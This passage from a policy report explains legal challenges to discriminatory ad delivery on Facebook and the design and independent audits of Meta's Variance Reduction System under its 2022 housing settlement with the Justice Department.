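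*Liapes v. Facebook*, decided by the California Court of Appeal in 2023, deals more directly with ad delivery. Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman, alleged that Facebook's targeting tools and delivery algorithm had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex, in violation of California's civil rights law. The court allowed the case to proceed and held that Section 230 did not bar it, reasoning that an algorithm that uses people's age and sex to direct ads makes Facebook more like a content developer.

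Both courts were deciding whether a case could continue, so they assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Neither decision would have bound the New York court where the Justice Department sued. That court would have had to deal with *Force v. Facebook* (2019), in which its appeals court, the Second Circuit, held that Section 230 protected Facebook's use of algorithms to match users with content. *Force* was about posts by Hamas, not housing ads, and the department could have argued that selecting people by race is different. Still, Meta's Section 230 defense had a better chance in New York than *Vargas* and *Liapes* suggest.

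### Standing

Private plaintiffs in federal court must show that they personally suffered a concrete injury, which is difficult when the injury is not being shown an ad. Vargas met this requirement by alleging that she and a white friend had sat side by side and searched Facebook for housing using the same criteria, and that the friend had received more ads for homes in the areas Vargas preferred.

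Neuhtah Opiotennione sued apartment managers in the Washington area, alleging that they had used Facebook's tools to keep their ads from older people like her. In *Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management* (2025), the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of her case because she had not shown a concrete injury of her own. The two rulings do not necessarily conflict, since Vargas described a search that had produced worse results for her, but most users have no way to compare their results with someone else's.

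The government does not face this obstacle. The Fair Housing Act lets the Justice Department sue over a "pattern or practice" of discrimination, and the department used that power in its complaint and also took over HUD's charge. Fair housing enforcement against algorithms therefore depends heavily on whether the government wants to bring cases.

### Education, job and credit ads

The most detailed ruling on ad delivery so far came in a case about education ads. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in a local court in Washington, D.C. It alleged that Meta steered for-profit college ads toward Black users and public college ads toward white users, the pattern Imana and colleagues had found in their tests. The center sued under the District's consumer protection law, arguing in part that Meta had violated the District's Human Rights Act.

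On July 24, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia rejected all of Meta's arguments for dismissal in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. On Section 230, she held that the alleged harm came from Meta's steering, not from the colleges' ads, even though Meta would have had nothing to steer without them. On disparate impact, she found that the center had linked a specific practice to a disparity. She did not examine whether relevance might justify it.

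Standing was easier to establish than in *Opiotennione* because the District's consumer law lets public interest organizations sue on behalf of a class of consumers. Meta objected that the center had not said how many Black users in the District received the ads, let alone how many attended the colleges and fared worse. Judge Williams left this question for later.

One part of the ruling, however, could count against the government. Meta had argued that the center's claim belonged under a local ban on ads that "indicate" a business will refuse people service. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia held that this ban did not apply, because the center was complaining about steering and not about what the ads indicated, but that the center could use a broader provision. Section 804(c) of the Fair Housing Act also uses the word "indicates", and a federal judge who read it the same way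 would probably reject a claim about ad delivery under that section.

The order required Meta to answer the complaint by August 14, 2025. It held that the center had alleged enough for the case to continue, but did not decide whether Meta had discriminated.

Meta has also faced complaints about job ads in the United States and Europe. In December 2022, Real Women in Trucking, a group representing female truck drivers, filed a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleging that Meta steered job ads by sex and age even when employers wanted to reach everyone. The campaign group Global Witness tested job ads in the Netherlands and found that more than 90% of the people Facebook showed a receptionist ad to were women. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated by sex. France's Defender of Rights, an official watchdog, reached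 a similar conclusion later that year, calling the practice indirect discrimination, which is roughly the European equivalent of disparate impact. Neither opinion is legally binding.

For credit ads, the U.S. Department of Justice mentioned only targeting. It alleged that in April 2021 advertisers could still target these ads using options that Facebook had claimed to prohibit.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

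The US government has since turned against disparate-impact liability, the theory that best fits ad delivery. On April 23, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible". That September, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), HUD told its enforcement staff to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination over those based on disparate impact. HUD also revoked guidance that it considered inconsistent with the Fair Housing Act.

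On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed to remove its disparate-impact rule and leave the matter to the courts. It cited the order's position that the law should guarantee equal opportunity, not equal outcomes, and that disparate-impact liability creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination whenever outcomes differ. HUD also said that its rule no longer reflected the developing case law and that courts had less reason to follow it after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes.

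The point about deference is sound, but the claim of a presumption is overstated. Under the 2013 test, a plaintiff must prove that a practice caused the disparity, and a defendant with a good justification can still win.

HUD (2026) had not finalized the proposal when it issued a supplement on August 10 that would remove similar provisions from its rules for recipients of federal funds. In the supplement, HUD argued that disparate-impact liability pushes organizations to balance outcomes by race, which the Constitution may forbid. The same objection could apply to a platform that estimates users' race to correct who sees its ads. Comments on the supplement closed on October 9, according to Williams (2026) in *Memo to Members*, and HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

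The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has moved faster. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported in April that the bureau had finalized a rule dropping disparate impact under the main law against credit discrimination. The rule removes one federal route for challenging how credit ads are delivered.

HUD cannot do the same to housing claims by repealing its own rule, because they rest on the Fair Housing Act itself. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. The majority relied on the words "otherwise make unavailable", which refer to an action's results, not its motive. It also noted that appeals courts were already allowing such claims when Congress amended the Act in 1988 and left those words unchanged. Only Congress or the Supreme Court can undo that holding. Lehman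 (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, explains that without HUD's test to guide them, courts would have to decide when claims are viable.

Private plaintiffs and states can therefore still bring the kind of case the Justice Department brought in 2022, though standing is an obstacle for private plaintiffs. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, including in housing (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

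## The Variance Reduction System and how it was audited

The Justice Department sued Meta and settled with it on June 21, 2022, and Judge John Koeltl approved the settlement six days later. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied all wrongdoing, and both sides agreed that the settlement was neither an admission nor a finding of liability. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, which was then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act and about what its advertising business took in every 32 seconds in 2021.

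The penalty mattered much less than the changes Meta agreed to make to its housing ads:

- It would stop using Special Ad Audiences for them by the end of 2022 and would not bring back the original lookalike tool.
- It would keep the 2019 ban on targeting categories related to protected groups. It also had to show the department any new category 30 days before adding it, and needed the court's approval if the department objected.
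- It would build a system to bring the audience that saw each ad closer to the eligible audience in sex and estimated race.

The last of these became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It did not exist yet in June 2022, so the parties gave themselves until December to agree on how well it had to work. If they had failed, the settlement would have lapsed and the Justice Department would have taken its case to trial. They agreed on January 9, 2023, after a short extension, and court oversight was then set to last until June 27, 2026.

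### How the system works

The VRS starts from a baseline called the eligible share. Meta counts the ads of any kind that the eligible audience saw in the past 30 days and calculates the percentage each group saw. If an audience is half women, but the women scroll more and saw 55% of the ads, their eligible share is 55%. The baseline is roughly the mix of viewers an ad would get if Meta placed it at random in front of the people the advertiser targeted.

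Once the ad is running, Meta calculates each group's delivered share, which is its percentage of the ad's own impressions. The variance is half the sum of the gaps between the two shares, ignoring plus and minus signs:

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose the eligible shares are 50% men and 50% women, and 400 of the first 1,000 impressions go to men and 600 to women. The delivered shares are 40% and 60%, so the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%, meaning 10% of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible shares. Meta can't take back ads it has already shown, so it would have to show 600 of the next 1,000 to men.

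Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and uses BISG to estimate their race from surname and place of residence. Meta assigns each user to one of four groups (Black, Hispanic, white or other) if the estimated probability for that group is above 50%. It adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy, to stop anyone from using them to work out an individual's estimated race.

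*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Meta staff, explains how the system corrects the mix of people who see a housing ad. When the ad enters an auction, a machine-learning model receives data on which groups have seen it too much or too little so far, along with a string of numbers that summarizes the user's behavior on Meta's apps. The model does not receive the user's race or sex. It can raise or, in one version of the system, lower the ad's bid for that user.

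Meta trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from scores for its actions. The score was the number of impressions that went to underserved groups minus the number that went to overserved ones. Meta scored impressions only in batches, so the model got no feedback on individual decisions, but over many batches it could still learn which kinds of behavior were associated with which group. Special Ad Audiences had shown that software can sort people by sex without data on their sex, and the VRS uses the same kind of correlation to even out an audience.

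The system has separate models for sex and race, and raises a bid only if both models indicate an increase. It then multiplies the advertiser's bid by a fixed number. In the earlier example of two landlords, ad A lost the auction for users in group 2 with a total value of 5 cents against 7. If the multiplier were two (an invented figure), ad A's total value would rise to 9 cents and it would win. Meta chose the real upward multiplier so that it would move a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time. The downward multiplier was stronger, and would move an ad to the bottom about 85% of the time.

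Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions on live ads for two weeks. Raising bids alone cut the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 54% for sex and 30% for race. Both raising and lowering bids cut it by 76% for sex and 54% for race. These are relative reductions, and the paper does not give the actual shares. A 54% cut could mean a fall from half of all ads to 23%, or from 10% to under 5%.

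### The targets and Guidehouse's reports

The Justice Department (2023) told the court that the parties had agreed on targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is within a threshold. The settlement does not cap the variance of every ad. The targets rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed fixed.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked whether Meta met the VRS compliance metrics. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. The results are in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (June 2023) and in four later reports with the same title, from October 2023, March 2024, June 2024 and October 2024. The table shows coverage for ads with at least 300 impressions and a variance of at most 10%.

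| Reporting period | Sex: target | Sex: result | Race: target | Race: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 80.6% | 87.6% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| May–August 2023 | 84.8% | 93.5% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| September–December 2023 | 90.2% | 93.8% | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| January–April 2024 | 90.2% | 94.2% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| May–August 2024 | 90.2% | 93.7% | 80.1% | 83.8% |

Meta met every target, though by little more than a percentage point for race in late 2023 and early 2024. It also met the lower targets set for a stricter 5% threshold. In mid-2024, 64.0% of ads were within 5% for race, against a target of 56.8%.

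A 10% threshold protects small groups much less than large ones, because it is a percentage of all impressions and not of any one group's. If Black users' eligible share is 10% and none of them see the ad, the variance can still be exactly 10%, which passes. A share that low is realistic, since BISG classed only 7% of people as Black in a sample that Guidehouse built from census data to resemble the US population. Nothing suggests that Meta's ads were skipping Black users altogether.

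Guidehouse's main check was to recalculate variance and coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. Its figures matched Meta's exactly in all five reports. That shows Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but if the totals had been wrong, Guidehouse would have reached the same wrong answer.

To test the steps before the totals, Guidehouse made up data on users and ads and had Meta process it. In the first report, this showed how much the results depend on technical choices:

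- Privacy noise made Meta look worse. It reduced coverage at the 10% threshold from 96.0% to 85.3%. When Meta processed the same data 30 times, the measured variance of one ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%.
- The BISG cutoff mattered even more. When Guidehouse required a probability of 60% instead of 50% to assign a race, coverage without noise fell from 96.0% to 59.5%.

Guidehouse accepted the 50% cutoff because it is common practice. The data was artificial, so a stricter cutoff might reduce real coverage much less. But for part of this period Meta was passing the race test by a point or two, and its pass depended on the 50% cutoff.

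The reviews also found problems. In late 2023, about a tenth of the samples Meta used to measure eligible audiences were more than 25% smaller than they should have been. In early 2024, Meta left out some housing ads that advertisers had also labeled as job or credit ads. Guidehouse estimated the effects and concluded that Meta had still met its targets.

Guidehouse had no direct access to Meta's internal systems and did not run test ads. It could ask for more information and, if Meta refused, take the dispute through a process that ended with the judge. But it verified only the agreed metrics, which do not measure what the VRS cost advertisers or how many people saw their ads.

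### An outside test

In 2025, Imana and colleagues published a test of the VRS that did not rely on Meta's data. Advertisers must declare housing ads, and declaring one turns the VRS on, so the researchers could not compare the same housing ad with the system on and off. Instead, they ran ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, each once without a label and once labeled as a housing ad.

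Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget, with an audience drawn from North Carolina voter records and balanced by race and sex. Half of the 36 pairs measured race and the other half measured sex. As in earlier studies, the researchers inferred race from the region where people saw the ad.

The VRS did what Meta said it would. In all 18 pairs, the variance by race was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the VRS brought it below 5%. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 ads without the VRS, so there was less to reduce.

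The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of the ads that ran with the VRS on. This is somewhat circular, since a system that pulled every ad toward the wrong mix would also score well. But they could check the estimate against the makeup of their audience. Their lists were half Black and half white, but Meta matched more of the white voters to accounts, so the audience was about 43% Black, close to the 42% average for the ads with the VRS on.

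The VRS is limited because it reproduces the demographic mix of the audience the advertiser supplies. If that audience is mostly white, the VRS will keep delivery mostly white.

With the VRS on, the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. A likely reason is that the advertiser was using the same budget to pay for slots the ad would otherwise have lost. In four of the six pairs for the hair product ad, which Meta had been showing disproportionately to Black users, both groups being compared saw less of the ad with the VRS on. In a fifth pair, one group saw much less of it and the other did not see correspondingly more.

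The test ads had small budgets and ran in one state, and Meta might deliver real housing ads with larger budgets differently. The two versions of each ad went to different people to keep them from competing with each other, so other advertisers' bids could explain some of the gap in any one pair. The test also depends on the housing label changing nothing except whether the VRS applies. These problems are unlikely to explain the reduction in racial variance because it is so consistent, but the cost figures call for more caution.

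### Job and credit ads

The settlement covers only housing, but Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it planned to extend the VRS to US job and credit ads later that year. It did so voluntarily, without the court-ordered targets or Guidehouse's checks. It later announced that it would add insurance and other financial products from early 2025.

Imana and colleagues reran the hair product ad on three audiences, labeling it as a job ad or a credit ad. Black users received 60–65% of impressions with no label and 43–44% with the housing label. With the job and credit labels, they received 55–60%, and the variance stayed above 10%. The researchers concluded that Meta was applying looser standards where the settlement did not bind it. One hair product ad is weak evidence of how Meta delivers real job ads, but Meta could settle the question by publishing its targets and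 coverage for job and credit ads.

### Objections to the design

Imana and colleagues also criticized the settlement's terms, and some of their objections would hold even if Meta met every target.

The targets are based on impressions, so repeated views by the same person all count. Suppose men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, and Meta shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. The impressions are evenly split, so the variance is zero. The researchers would instead measure reach, the number of different people who see the ad. Timmaraju and colleagues wrote that they used impressions because the requirements for housing ads were expressed that way, so the objection applies to the settlement at least as much as to Meta's engineering.

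Coverage also gives every ad the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million, so Meta could in theory correct the small ads and leave the biggest ones alone. The researchers estimated the possible effect using 32,867 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. The race target for ads with more than 1,000 impressions allows 19% of ads to fail. Leaving out the largest 19% of the political ads would exempt 79% of all their impressions.

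There is no evidence that Meta did this. The Justice Department said the VRS would operate on all housing ads. In every Guidehouse report, ads with more than 1,000 impressions had slightly better coverage than the wider group with at least 300. The very largest ads could still have had poor results, which Guidehouse could have checked because it had the impression counts for each ad.

The third objection is that the settlement allows "leveling down", which means making delivery more equal by showing an ad less to the favored group without showing it more to the other. The targets don't prevent total impressions from falling. The results for the hair product ad suggest this can happen in practice.

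In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer based on this research, Ebadolahi (2025) adds that the VRS covers only race and sex, not the Fair Housing Act's other grounds, such as disability and religion. It also doesn't account for combinations of race and sex. If an audience is a quarter each Black men, Black women, white men and white women, Meta could show an ad only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, and the variance would be zero for both race and sex even though no Black women saw the ad.

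### Splitting the budget

To find out whether the extra cost was unavoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They divided the $20 into four campaigns of $5, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with a single $20 campaign under the VRS. They ran this comparison 36 times, and in the great majority of cases splitting the budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. The method is also easy for advertisers to understand, whereas Meta does not tell them how the VRS has changed their bids.

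The researchers presented this as proof that a better approach is possible, not as a finished solution, because equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions. It would also be hard to implement. Landlords can't target housing ads by sex under the 2019 rules and usually don't know the race of the people they target, so Meta would have to split the budget for them. To do that, it would have to sort individual users into campaigns by sex and estimated race, which the VRS avoids. A system that openly sets aside money for each race would also be easier to challenge in a lawsuit alleging intentional discrimination, even if it served everyone better.

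### After December 2024

The Justice Department's web page on the case lists the five Guidehouse reports and an update to the fifth dated December 19, 2024. No later report appears to be public, although five more four-month reporting periods were due to finish before oversight ended. The reviews may still have continued, since the settlement required Guidehouse to send its reports to Meta and the department but did not require anyone to publish them.

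Meta's obligation to run the VRS and the court's power to enforce it lasted only for the term of the settlement. Unless the parties extended the term, Meta has been free since June 27, 2026 to change the system or switch it off. The Justice Department's promise not to sue Meta over the same allegations also lasted only for the term. The department permanently gave up only the claims it had when the settlement took effect in June 2022, so it could still bring a new case over how Meta has delivered housing ads since then.
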